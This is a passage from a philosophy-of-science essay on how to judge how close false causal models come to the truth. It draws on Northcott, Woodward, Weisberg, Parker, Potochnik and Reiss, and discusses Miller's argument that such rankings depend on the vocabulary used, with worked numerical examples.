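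Northcott rejects giving a and b 2 each and their interaction 4 so that the shares add up to the whole. The interaction's share would depend on an arbitrary choice of which causes we pay attention to, and the division assumes that each cause has a single strength in every context. The shares also depend on which contrasts we choose. If we compare b's actual value with a half instead of zero, the baseline effect is 1. Raising a alone then adds 4, raising b alone adds 1, and raising both adds 7, which leaves 2 for the interaction. So a's share doubles from 2 to 4 because we changed the contrast for b. On Northcott's definition, a's strength stays at 6 because b's actual value is still 1.

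Another worry is that the strength we assign to a cause depends on the order in which we remove the causes. If we remove a first, the effect falls by 6, and removing b then lowers it by 2. If we remove b first, these numbers are reversed. Northcott replies that neither order is privileged, because a cause may have several strengths. Here, each cause has a strength of 6 when the other is present and 2 when the other is absent.

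This solves the accounting problem, but it also means a model can get every strength right in one situation and still be wrong about how the causes work together. The next two models contain no interaction.

| a | b | True effect | Model 4: 4a + 4b | Model 5: 6a + 6b − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

When a and b are both 1, Model 5 gives the right effect and the right strengths, 6 and 6, so its summed error is zero. Model 4 gives strengths of 4 and 4, for a summed error of 4. But if someone removes both causes, Model 5 predicts that the effect will fall by 12, when it actually falls by 8.

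A defender of the account can reply that Model 5 is accurate about this one situation, and that a perfect score there was never meant to cover others. Where b is 0, the true strength of a is 2 but Model 5 still gives 6, so testing the model against a different background reveals the error. This reply seems right to me. But anyone who wants to judge a model over a range of situations then has to choose the backgrounds and decide how much each one counts, and the definition of causal strength doesn't determine either choice.

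### Explanations as answers to what-if questions

In *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, the philosopher James Woodward starts from a range of situations rather than a single one. He argues that an explanation shows how the phenomenon it explains would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. Within its domain, it must therefore be at least approximately right about both the causal relations or laws by which some quantities depend on others and the values we put into them.

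Newton's law of gravity, for example, gives very nearly the right force for any two masses at any ordinary distance, and we know the mass of the sun and its distance from the earth well enough to apply it. The law fails in strong gravitational fields, where general relativity is more accurate. According to Woodward, it explains the paths of the planets despite this failure. He adds that nearly every theory we have fails under some conditions, so a stricter standard would leave science with almost no explanations.

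He allows an explanation to be wrong about what the things in it ultimately are. Late nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a mechanical ether, which doesn't exist, but many of their generalisations about how light reflects, refracts and interferes were correct or nearly so. J. J. Thomson believed that electrons were spread evenly through the atom, but he discovered their negative charge by observing how electric and magnetic fields affected them.

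Woodward treats some very unrealistic models in the same way. One model of fluids confines the fluid to the points of a flat hexagonal grid, where each point interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Real fluids don't have this structure, but some of the dependencies in the model also hold in them. Some realists want more than this, since shared dependencies don't establish whether there are electrons or an ether. Woodward claims only that an explanation can succeed before anyone has settled such questions.

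A causal strength is the answer to one what-if question, so the summed error in the three-model example tests a model on one such question per cause. Woodward's requirement covers the whole pattern of dependence within the domain, so Model 5 fails it if the domain includes situations where both causes are absent.

Woodward's account is less helpful for ranking false models. He says that one theory gives more explanatory information than another if it correctly answers every what-if question that the other does, and some more, though he doesn't claim that this is the only legitimate way to compare them. Model 4 is right about the first and last rows of the table, and Model 5 is right about the first three. Each is right about a row that the other gets wrong, so this comparison leaves them unranked, much as Popper's comparison of consequences did with false theories. Causal strengths do rank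 the two models, but only after someone has picked a situation.

Northcott and Woodward also disagree about how much a general theory of approximate truth can do. Northcott offers an exact formal definition, while Woodward doubts that any general treatment can apply to every subject, because how good an approximation is depends on the particular theories and claims involved. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Northcott's formula for strength has the same form in every science but gives no number until someone supplies an effect, a background and a contrast from the subject being studied.

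### Backup causes

Causal strengths are least intuitive when another cause would have produced the same effect if the first had not. Northcott discusses Elliott Sober's story in which Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have shot him if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot killed Moriarty, yet it seems to have made no difference, because Moriarty would have died anyway.

Northcott answers by distinguishing two comparisons. Holmes's shot has a strength of 1 compared with nobody firing, and 0 compared with Watson firing instead. Both numbers are correct, but for different questions. To get the first number, however, we have to specify that Watson doesn't fire. If we remove Holmes's shot and let the consequences follow, as the definition normally allows, Watson shoots and the strength is 0. A model of the death that left out Holmes's shot would then contain no error, which is hard to accept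 if the question is what killed Moriarty.

A summed error does worse when both causes actually operate. Suppose two fires reach a house at once, and either would have burned it down. Taking away one fire changes nothing, so each has a strength of 0. A model that leaves out both fires gives each the right strength and has a summed error of 0, even though it wrongly predicts that the house survives.

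Northcott accepts that causes are likely to have low strengths in such cases, which he treats as interactions where the causes together do less than the sum of what each would do alone. The obvious fix is to add the pair of fires to the list as a separate item. Compared with no fire, the pair has a strength of 1, which the empty model gets wrong. This works, but the list soon becomes long. Three causes have seven combinations (three single, three pairs and one trio) and ten causes have 1,023, and someone must decide how much weight each gets.

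### Finding out the true strengths

All these calculations assume that we know what would have happened otherwise. The true strengths were given in the three-model example, but in practice someone has to find them out. Northcott admits that this is often difficult in history, where nobody can run the experiment. To estimate how many Iraqi children would have died without sanctions, one might look at death rates before the sanctions or in similar countries without sanctions. If these comparisons aren't good enough, we don't know how strong a cause the sanctions were.

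He replies that a quantity can be hard to measure and still have a definite value. The definition also implies what evidence would help, which is data from cases where the cause differs and the background is as similar as possible. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between two models now without such data.

Without such data, it is easy to mistake a model that fits well for one that identifies the right cause. During the London cholera epidemic of 1849, people who lived on higher ground were much less likely to catch the disease. A model that gave altitude a high causal strength would have matched the figures well. But higher districts also had cleaner water, and according to Northcott, dirty water had the high causal strength, not altitude. Discovering the mistake would have required comparing people at different heights whose water was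 equally dirty.

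## What is the model supposed to be close to?

A London doctor in 1849 could have used the altitude model to predict which districts would send him the most cholera patients. An official who wanted to prevent the disease could not have relied on it, because moving families uphill does little good if they keep drinking dirty water. They would have judged the model against different facts about the city, so they had different targets of approximation.

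Models 1 to 3 show how much the target matters. The true strengths of causes A, B and C are 8, 3 and 1. Model 1 leaves out C, Model 2 leaves out A, and Model 3 makes A too weak by 4 and B too strong by 4. These are their errors for three different targets:

| Target | True value | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three strengths | 8, 3 and 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Total effect | 12 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
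| Strength of C alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Model 1 is the best of the three on all the strengths together, but the worst on C alone. Someone might well care only about C, for example because it is the only cause they can remove. If they relied on Model 1, they would conclude that removing C achieves nothing. Model 2 would give them the right answer, even though it leaves out two thirds of the whole effect.

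### What goes into a target

The target depends on which effect we choose and whether we express it in units or as a percentage. Removing A lowers the true effect by 8 units, from 12 to 4, which is a fall of 67%. Model 1 also predicts a fall of 8 units, but from a total of 11, which is a fall of 73%.

The ranking also depends on the contrast chosen for A. If A is contrasted with its usual level instead of its absence, Models 1 and 2 tie with an error of 1 each, and Model 3, which tied with Model 2 on the old contrast, comes last. If Model 3's figure for A shrinks in proportion to the true one, from 4 to 0.5, it is wrong about A by 0.5 and still wrong about B by 4, so its total error is 4.5.

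Which model is closer also depends on the range of conditions considered and how much each condition counts. Model 4 was wrong by 2 when exactly one of its two causes was present, and Model 5 was wrong by 4 when both were absent. If the four combinations of the causes count equally, each model has an average error of 1. If both causes are absent only one time in ten, and the other three combinations are equally common, Model 4's average rises to 1.2 and Model 5's falls to 0.4. Model 4 is still better in the worst case.

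McDonald (2022) argues in *Actual Causation* that a causal model is accurate only relative to a set of background possibilities, which she calls a modal profile. For instance, "the lamp comes on whenever someone presses the switch" may be accurate if the set excludes power cuts.

The level of detail can change the ranking too. Model 3 does best if we ask only which causes are at work, since it makes no mistakes and the other two make one each, but only Model 1 correctly identifies the strongest cause. Historical linguists face a similar choice when they draw family trees in which languages split and never affect each other again. Vassend points out that real languages often borrow from each other after they split, so it makes more sense to ask how tree-like their history was. A tree may be good enough for showing which languages share an ancestor, but it will mislead someone who wants to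 know where the words of English came from.

Finally, one has to decide whether the model should match only the results or also the process that produces them. Philosophers disagree most about this choice, and a well-known model of segregated cities shows why.

### Similarity in stated respects

In the 1970s Thomas Schelling asked whether a city could become segregated even if nobody strongly wanted it to. He put dimes and nickels on a chessboard to represent two groups of people. The coins start in random positions, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The coins end up in segregated clusters. Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, shows a computer version in which 2,000 agents on a 51 by 51 grid settled into such clusters after 14 steps.

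Philadelphia is racially diverse as a whole, but its neighbourhoods form racial clusters. Schelling's model resembles the city in that respect. Schelling offered his mechanism only as one way the clusters could have formed, and the resemblance doesn't show that Philadelphia's formed that way.

The philosopher Ronald Giere proposed in 1988 that a model should resemble its target system in certain "respects and degrees". For the pendulum law, the respect might be the period and the degree might be agreement to within 1%. This restriction answers Nelson Goodman's objection that similarity is too easy to find. Given a green square, a red square and a red circle, no pair is obviously the most alike, because one pair shares a shape and another a colour. If we specify colour, the two red shapes are the most alike.

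Weisberg thinks Giere was on the right track but gave too few details. He starts from the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky, who compared things by listing their features. Shared features make two things more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less similar. Tversky let the features unique to each thing carry different weights, because his subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

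Weisberg divides the features into attributes, such as the degree of clustering, and mechanisms, such as the rule by which people move. With weights included, his measure of the similarity between a model m and its target t is

S(m, t) = [θf(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ)] / [θf(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρf(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ) + αf(Mₐ − Tₐ) + βf(Mₘ − Tₘ) + γf(Tₐ − Mₐ) + δf(Tₘ − Mₘ)]

M stands for the features of the model and T for the features of the target. The subscript a marks attributes and the subscript m marks mechanisms. Mₐ ∩ Tₐ is the set of attributes that the two share, Mₐ − Tₐ is the set only the model has, and Tₐ − Mₐ is the set only the target has. The function f gives the total weight of the features in a set, and in the simplest case it counts them. The Greek letters set the importance of each kind of match or mismatch. The result lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that the model and target match on every listed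 feature.

Suppose the list for Schelling's model has six items. The model and the city share two attributes (there are segregated clusters, and small ones grow into large ones) and one mechanism (people move when too few neighbours are like them). The model also has a perfectly regular grid (an attribute) and the same preference for everyone (a mechanism), which the city lacks. The city has one mechanism that the model lacks, banks that refuse mortgages in certain districts. If every item counts equally, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5.

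Someone who only wants to show how segregation could arise doesn't need the model's mechanisms to match the city's. For this goal, Weisberg counts only the shared attributes and those that only the model has, which gives a score of 2/3. Attributes that only the city has are left out, so a model could score a perfect 1 by sharing a single attribute with the city and having no others. If the goal is to describe the city completely and without distortion, all six terms count.

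The score also depends on what is on the list, so it can change without anyone learning anything new about the model. A historian who adds three causes of segregation that Schelling left out lowers the overall similarity from 3/6 to 3/9. Someone who removes the grid from the list as irrelevant raises the score for possible explanations from 2/3 to 1.

Weisberg accepts this consequence. He says that similarity depends partly on the modeller's intentions, so it should change when the intentions do. Ideally, background theory determines which features deserve extra weight, but in much of biology and social science the theory isn't rich enough, and reasonable people will disagree. He still doesn't think the choice of weights is arbitrary, because whether certain weights serve a given goal is partly an empirical question.

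Still, the similarity judgement then depends mostly on which features are chosen. Psychologists had already made this complaint about Tversky's theory. *Respects for Similarity* quotes Murphy and Medin, who argued in 1985 that there is "no unique answer" to how similar one object is to another, because the weights change with context and task. They thought the real explanation was whatever determines which attributes people select.

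It is also unclear when a model shares a feature with its target. Khosrowi, in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, finds serious problems with three possible answers: that the features must be identical, close enough in quantity, or similar enough. Model 1 shows what can go wrong with the first two. Its total effect is 11 instead of 12. If shared features must be identical, Model 1 fails to match the total, just as Model 2 does with its total of 4. If a difference of 1 is close enough, Model 1 matches the total, but then it also matches the strength of C, which it leaves out. Requiring the features to be similar enough looks circular, since similarity is what we were trying to explain.

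Another difficulty arises because Weisberg simplifies the weights by letting the weight of a set of features be the sum of its members' weights. A given mistake then counts just as much against a model whatever other mistakes accompany it. But if we want to know the total effect, Model 3's mistake about A does no harm, because its mistake about B cancels it. We can add the total to the list of features, but then we have already decided what the model is for.

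### The part that someone puts forward as true

Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics, chooses a different target. In *Models and the locus of their truth* (2011), he discusses Johann Heinrich von Thünen's nineteenth-century model of farming around a single town, which lies in the middle of a uniform plain with no navigable river and no contact with the outside world. Farmers pay more for transport the further they live from the town, so different kinds of farming form rings around it.

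No real town has such surroundings. Mäki argues that the model can still be true, because it only needs to be true about how distance and transport costs affect land use. The uniform plain keeps differences in soil and terrain from obscuring that effect. The fact that real plains have rivers is therefore a relevant objection only if rivers change how distance affects land use.

On this view, we can't judge a model until we know which parts of it its user presents as true, and we can't learn this from the equations alone. Chakravartty makes a similar point by comparing science with art. He borrows Goodman's idea that a truthful representation is of little use to someone who doesn't know its conventions. For example, a physicist who sees a planet drawn as a point knows that nobody is making a claim about its size.

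Mäki's approach gives a fair reading of models whose users are clear about their claims, but it is easier to abuse when users are unclear. After a failed prediction, a modeller can always say that the part that failed was never meant to be true. If someone offered Model 2 as an account of the whole effect and was out by 8, they could defend it afterwards by saying they had meant to describe only B and C.

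### Judging models by their purpose

Stating a model's purpose is one way to prevent such retreats. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Wendy Parker argues that scientists should assess models by whether they are adequate for particular purposes. She thinks it is usually misguided to test whether a whole model is true, because scientists generally know from the start that it isn't. It can also be dangerous, because people who think a good fit with observations has confirmed "the model" may trust its other results when they have no reason to.

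Parker distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if similar studies with the same model would often reach the wrong conclusion. A model is adequate for a type of use if it is very likely to achieve the purpose whenever people use it that way, so a single success isn't enough. Her example is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will rise above certain hazardous levels within 48 hours.

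These purposes already specify much of the target. The hurricane forecast specifies an effect, a threshold, a period and a set of places. Some purposes specify the mechanism too, because people may want to reach a correct prediction for roughly the right reasons. When a purpose is vague, Parker says evaluators should first work out what would count as success. For example, two people who want to explain how a drug affects the brain may disagree about what an explanation is. Some purposes also allow degrees of success, which Parker ranks from the minimum someone would accept to the most they want. A model is fitter for the purpose if it reliably reaches a higher rank.

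Adequacy for a purpose differs from closeness to the truth because it also depends on the users, their methods and the circumstances. Parker describes a study of flood protection and fresh water in the Rhine delta in which the researchers needed a model fast enough to compare many policies within a five-year programme. They also praised the model for being transparent and easy to adapt. Its speed made it more useful but no more accurate. But very accurate equations may be too complicated for their users to learn anything from. A model's purpose can therefore determine which facts it should get right, but a model that gets them right may still not be useful to its users.

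A less accurate model sometimes suits a purpose better. A modeller may leave out a known process to see how much it contributes. If she knows the total effect is 12 and wants to find out how much A contributes, Model 2 is useful because it leaves out A and gives 4, so its error of 8 is A's contribution.

Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard of evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from those who use them. Her case comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational study of communities of microbes. A laboratory that doesn't know who will use its data can hardly judge whether the data suit a purpose nobody has thought of yet.

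### Patterns chosen by research aims

In *Truth and Reality*, Potochnik goes further and denies that science generally aims at true accounts of the phenomena it studies. She thinks scientists instead learn about causal patterns, which are regular ways some things depend on others. These patterns can have exceptions and hold only within limits. A single phenomenon contains many of them, and scientists choose which to study according to their interests.

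Potochnik's main example is the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that don't interact. The law can explain why the pressure in a balloon doubled when someone halved its volume. The van der Waals equation is more accurate, but she regards it as describing a more specific pattern with a narrower scope. She argues that the simpler law often gives the better explanation, because the details it distorts aren't part of the pattern in question.

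She sets three conditions for such an explanation. The phenomenon must contain the pattern, the pattern must account for the fact to be explained, and it must meet the needs of the people who want the explanation. The ideal gas law meets all three for someone who has forgotten how pressure depends on volume. It fails the third for someone who remembers the law but thought that the gas had also become hot enough to burst the balloon, because that person needs to know about a different cause.

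This approach still relies on approximate truth. Potochnik's first condition requires the causal claims to be approximately true, not merely true for a particular group of researchers. The relation between pressure and volume has to hold at least roughly in the balloon, whoever is asking. She has narrowed what the model must be close to, from everything about the gas to the way its pressure depends on its volume.

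Potochnik's account is most persuasive when the distorted details have little to do with the pattern. It is harder to apply to Model 3, which contains all the right causes and gives the right total but is badly wrong about A and B. Whether Model 3 captures the pattern depends on whether "the pattern" means that all three causes raise the effect or that A raises it more than B does. Her third condition, which concerns what the audience wants to know, helps to choose between these two patterns, but Model 3 is still wrong about the second.

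### Targets that someone picks afterwards

If interests set the target, anyone can make a model look good by choosing their interests after seeing its results. The three causes can be combined in seven ways, so there are seven joint effects to ask about. Model 1 is exactly right about three of them: A, B, and A with B. Model 2 is exactly right about B, C, and B with C. Model 3 is exactly right about C, A with B, and all three causes together. Supporters of each model can therefore pick three questions that it gets exactly right.

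These claims of accuracy are true. Model 2 is exactly right about C, regardless of when someone mentions it. But the timing affects how much we can learn from its success. If someone picks one of the seven questions at random before looking at any results, each model has only a 3/7 chance of a perfect score. If a model's supporters pick the question afterwards, it is certain to get a perfect score, so that score is no reason to trust the model on the other questions.

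Fixing the target in advance prevents this kind of selection, provided that one also fixes the range of conditions, the measure of error and the size of an acceptable error. For instance, an error of 1 in the total effect counts as a success or a failure for Model 1 depending on how large an error is acceptable. The test of Parker's hurricane model is stricter, because the hazardous sea levels and the 48 hours are fixed before the storm arrives.

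Choosing the target in advance isn't enough, however. Someone who already knows that Model 2 leaves out A can announce beforehand that they will test it only on C, and the test will be as uninformative as if they had chosen C after seeing the results. It is better to base the target on how people will use the model, and to have it chosen by someone who doesn't know where the model goes wrong. Even then, the target may be too easy or may not matter much.

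Scientists shouldn't have to keep the same target forever. Weisberg notes that they sometimes discover that a property they had neglected is important, which gives them good reason to add it to the target. This is fine if they report the model's score on both the old and new targets, and test the model again on cases they haven't yet examined.

### Does usefulness make truth redundant?

If people choose targets to suit their purposes, it may seem simpler to ask whether a model serves the purpose and ignore truth. Reiss (2012) takes roughly this position in *Idealization and the Aims of Economics*, which defends instrumentalism, the view that economists should treat models as tools and judge them by their usefulness. Since all models are false, he argues, it is hard to see how economists could be aiming at truth, even partial or approximate truth. He adds that truth is redundant once we have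 usefulness.

This is plausible for the doctor who used altitude to predict where his patients would come from. If the predictions were good, he would gain little by learning that altitude wasn't the cause. It is less plausible for the official, who needed to know the effect of a change.

Suppose that people have only ever observed an effect with all three causes present, and that it has always been 12. The true strengths (8, 3 and 1) add up to 12, but so do the strengths in Model 3 (4, 7 and 1) and those in a model where A has no effect (0, 11 and 1). All three therefore predict the total equally well. Then someone removes A for the first time. The true strengths correctly imply that the effect will fall to 4, whereas Model 3 implies that it will fall only to 8, and the other model implies that it won't change.

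An instrumentalist can reply that the other two models weren't useful for predicting what happens without A. That is correct, but it doesn't make truth redundant in any interesting sense. A's strength is the difference between the effect with A and the effect without it, so a model that gets both effects right also has A's strength right. Saying that the model is right about A is redundant only in the way that it is redundant to say that a square has four sides, since the model has to be right about A whether or not we say so.

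Before anyone has removed A, nobody can observe which model will be useful for that purpose, so people have to judge from other things, such as what they know about how A works. According to Lehtinen, most methodologists of economics have abandoned instrumentalism. He illustrates one of its problems with Daniel Hausman's comparison to a car, whose driver needn't know much about what is under the hood until it stops working properly and someone may have to look.

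The instrumentalist could try every intervention and record the results. Three causes that are either present or absent give eight combinations to test, but ten give 1,024, and people who have to act will usually have tested only a few. They might assume that the causes add up, which would let them predict the untested combinations from the strengths of the ten causes. Those predictions will be reliable only if the assumption is at least approximately true, and Model 5 failed because the assumption was not.

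A model that has to predict the effects of new interventions must be close to the truth about how the effect depends on its causes, but not about everything. Woodward uses the example of the ether to show that physicists could be right about how light behaves and wrong about what it travels through. Reiss has a good case against demanding more truth than a model's purpose requires.

He also says that it is better to do what one can than to attempt the impossible. When nobody can find out the true strengths of the causes, as sometimes happens, a model that predicts their total effect well is worth having, as long as its users stop relying on it when they change one of the causes.

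## Does the verdict depend on the variables chosen?

In 1974 David Miller argued that a change of vocabulary can reverse the ranking of theories by their closeness to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most powerful and influential argument against measuring closeness to the truth by how alike possible worlds are. It is also a problem for measures based on causes, because the same facts about causes can often be expressed in different vocabularies.

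### Hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan

Miller describes the weather with the word "hot" and two invented words, "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan". A day is Minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry. A day is Arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

Miller calls a day "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy, but someone forecast that it would be cold, rainy and windy. Described in the ordinary terms, the forecast is wrong only about temperature. In Miller's terms, today is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, while the forecast was for a cold day that is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan, so it is wrong about all three variables.

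| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in Miller's words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The two versions of each forecast seem to mean the same thing, since no day could make one true and the other false. But in the new wording, the forecast that was closest to the truth is the furthest from it. With other invented words, any of the seven wrong forecasts could have only one mistake.

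Schurz and Weingartner's method has the same problem, because it depends on which consequences count as simple. Popper's original definition avoids it, because translation never changes what follows from what, but that definition can't rank one false theory above another.

Logic alone gives no reason to prefer our vocabulary to Miller's, because the definitions are equally complicated in both directions. Someone who grew up with his vocabulary could object that our words are artificial compounds, just as we might object to his. They would define a rainy day as one that is either both hot and Minnesotan or neither, and a windy day as one that is either both hot and Arizonan or neither.

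### Are some predicates more natural?

Realists about properties can reply that "rainy" picks out a real property and "Minnesotan" doesn't. The philosopher David Armstrong left it to developed science to discover which predicates pick out real properties. Our best guess would then be the basic terms of fundamental physics, such as "electron" or "mass". This may be a good reason to reject "Minnesotan", but it would also be a reason to reject "rainy", which isn't a term of fundamental physics either.

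Another difficulty, according to the Encyclopedia, is that we may not be able to tell from the evidence which of two forecasts is closer to the truth unless we already know which words are the natural ones. Suppose we learn only that today is rainy. In ordinary words, "cold, rainy and windy" must then be closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", because the two forecasts differ only about rain. In Miller's words, they differ only about whether the day is Minnesotan, which also depends on whether it is hot. If today is hot, the second forecast is closer in those words.

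The appeal to natural predicates requires some way to find out which properties are real. There might be evidence about this, and the Encyclopedia suggests checking whether a property enters into genuine causal relations. If that is the right test, the appeal depends on causation, and the causal replies to Miller become more important.

### Do the two vocabularies describe the same weather?

Measuring distances between states of affairs instead of between sentences doesn't by itself stop the verdict from depending on the variables chosen. The eight possible states of the weather have no built-in distances, and if we compare them by their features, we have to choose between Miller's features and the ordinary ones.

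In 1978 Tichý gave a bolder reply, denying that the two vocabularies express the same propositions. In the ordinary vocabulary, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" are neighbours because they differ in only one feature. Their supposed translations differ in three features, so they aren't neighbours. If both translations were correct, the same two possibilities would be both neighbours and not neighbours, so at least one translation must be wrong.

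The argument works only if the distances between possibilities are part of what makes them the possibilities they are. Classical mechanics can take either mass and position or mass and momentum as its basic quantities. People normally regard these as two versions of one theory, but on Tichý's view they might not be about the same possibilities. The Encyclopedia also describes two groups of researchers who have the same evidence and make corresponding forecasts, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other very far from it. This is hard to accept, since both groups would be equally well prepared for the rain. To avoid it, according to the Encyclopedia, a realist has to claim that some vocabularies really are better than others, which is the first reply again.

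### Does causal explanation survive translation?

In *The language dependence of accuracy*, Eric Barnes (1990) argued that science aims at knowledge and not merely at accuracy, and that knowledge, unlike accuracy, doesn't change when one translates a theory. The weather example suggests why. The forecaster who predicted a cold, dry and still day is right that the day is Minnesotan, but he inferred this from two false beliefs, that it is cold and that it is dry, so he can hardly claim to know it.

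In a later paper, Barnes proposed a solution that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. He based progress on "approximate causal explanation". He thinks this allows progress to be the same in every language and supports a more robust theory of progress than approximate truth does.

This is attractive because new words don't change what causes what. Rain flooded our street, and would have done so whatever people called it. But an account that scores a model cause by cause also has to change one cause while holding the others fixed, and the vocabulary determines what the others are. In a definition by Woodward that Eberhardt quotes, x is a direct cause of z relative to a set of variables if some possible intervention on x would change z while interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed.

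The flood shows how much this matters. Each strength below is the actual depth, 20 centimetres, minus the depth without the factor:

| Vocabulary | Factor removed | Resulting day | Depth (cm) | Strength (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hot | Cold, rainy, windy | 21 | −1 |
| Ordinary | Rainy | Hot, dry, windy | 0 | 20 |
| Ordinary | Windy | Hot, rainy, still | 19 | 1 |
| Miller's | Hot | Cold, dry, still | 0 | 20 |
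| Miller's | Minnesotan | Hot, dry, windy | 0 | 20 |
| Miller's | Arizonan | Hot, rainy, still | 19 | 1 |

"Hot" means the same in both vocabularies, but its strength changes from −1 in one to 20 in the other. If a day turns cold but stays Minnesotan and Arizonan, the rain and wind must stop too.

The choice of variables can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose Model 6 ignores heat, so it predicts 20 centimetres instead of 21 for a cold, rainy and windy day. Model 7 gets the effect of heat right but halves the effect of wind, so it predicts 19.5 instead of 19 for a hot, rainy and still day. Both are right that a dry day leaves no water. Model 7 is better in the ordinary vocabulary, where the summed errors are 1 for Model 6 and 0.5 for Model 7, but Model 6 is better in Miller's, where its summed error is 0 and Model 7's is still 0.5. Weighting errors by causal strength therefore doesn't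 solve Miller's problem.

The two scores differ because the two groups test the models on different days. Only the group that uses the ordinary vocabulary asks what would have happened on a cold, rainy and windy day, when Model 6 goes wrong. If both groups test the models on all four days in the table, Model 6 is out by 1 centimetre in total and Model 7 by 0.5, whichever vocabulary they use.

A measure of accuracy can stay the same when a model is translated into different variables if it compares the model's predictions with the true outcomes over an agreed list of situations, and weights the situations instead of the variables. Barnes seems to be right that the causal facts don't depend on language. But someone still has to choose the situations, and people usually do this by picking some variables and changing them one at a time.

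### Does it help to ask about one effect?

In *Verisimilitude*, Northcott (2013) still considers only models of particular situations, so he takes scientific progress to consist in mastering particular problems. He says this offers a new way to understand language dependence.

Some variables suit a particular effect better than others. Knowing whether a day is rainy almost settles how deep the water in the street is, because every dry day gives 0 and every rainy day gives about 20 centimetres. Knowing whether a day is "Minnesotan" does not, because a day that isn't Minnesotan may be hot and dry, with no water, or cold and wet, with 21 centimetres.

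Miller's words may be better for other effects. A weather station might have a lamp that lights up whenever its heat and rain sensors agree. We would know whether the lamp was on if we knew whether the weather was "Minnesotan", but knowing only whether it was "rainy" would give us no information about the lamp. A single general measure of closeness to the truth about the weather could not favour "rainy" for the flood and "Minnesotan" for the lamp.

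But the formula for causal strength can be applied to any variables, so it doesn't determine which ones to use. We also need a reason to prefer variables that determine the effect largely on their own. So naming the effect makes choosing variables easier but doesn't fully solve the problem.

### Variables that can be changed separately

A common requirement is that one can intervene on each variable separately. At a minimum, every combination of their values must be possible. This rules out a model that treats "hot", "rainy" and "Minnesotan" as three separate causes, since any two of them determine the third.

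Requiring every combination of values to be possible doesn't rule out Miller's vocabulary, because each of the eight combinations of "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" describes a possible day. The requirement has to be about what people or nature can actually do. Suppose the residents of the flooded street could cool it with a machine, keep the rain off with a roof and stop the wind with a screen. Each device changes one ordinary variable and works whether or not the others are there. To change only "hot" in Miller's vocabulary, the residents would have to use all three devices at once. Even if they connected the devices to a single switch, there would still be three mechanisms, and any one could break down on its own.

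The ordinary vocabulary does better on this test, and not because we are used to it. But the test depends on facts about mechanisms, which people have to discover. McDonald similarly suggests that when a causal model seems natural, it is because the model captures what we already understand about the causes in question. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to use the models to define causation, but it matters less to someone who already knows about roofs and screens and only wants to compare two models of a flood.

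The test also applies to real variables. Casini, Moneta and Capasso discuss total cholesterol, which combines LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose a unit of LDL adds one point of risk and a unit of HDL removes one. A drug that raises total cholesterol by 10 units could then raise the risk by 10 points, lower it by 10, or change it by any amount in between. A model that gives total cholesterol a single causal strength is neither close to the truth nor far from it until someone specifies how much HDL and LDL each change. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that the ambiguity would remain even with no random error and no hidden common causes, so more data of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

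In that case we know what the better variables are, but often nobody does. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, mentions brain scans, which measure thousands of tiny regions that researchers then group into larger ones. They may have put together regions that do different things. Spirtes also showed that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. *Green and grue causal variables* extends his result to linear models in general, and takes it to suggest that there is no "correct" set. It then explores how far possible interventions, or a preference for simpler systems, can help to select one. ("Grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented colour word, a relative of "Minnesotan".)

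Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's 2003 account of explanation puts no effective constraints on the choice of variables, and so can't show that the relatively abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes the best ones. Requiring that the variables allow separate interventions doesn't fully answer her objection, because such interventions can be possible at several levels of detail. For example, one can change the temperature of a whole street or of each house in it.

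### Causes that don't exist

Choosing variables is harder still when a model includes a cause that nobody could change because it doesn't exist. In the eighteenth century, many scientists believed that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, which flowed from hot things to cold ones and which nobody could create or destroy. Opponents of realism now often cite caloric theory as one that succeeded even though there is no such fluid.

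Caloric theory was very good at predicting the temperature of mixed hot and cold water. If one kilogram of water at 80 degrees gives up caloric to two kilograms at 20 degrees until they are equally warm, the mixture reaches 40 degrees. If the hot water had started at 50 degrees, the mixture would have reached 30. The hot water's starting temperature therefore has a strength of 10 degrees, relative to the contrast between 80 and 50. Modern physics gives the same answer, apart from small corrections.

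Heat from friction was harder to explain as a fluid stored in the metal. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that a blunt drill kept heating a brass cannon for as long as horses turned it, whereas a stored fluid should have run out.

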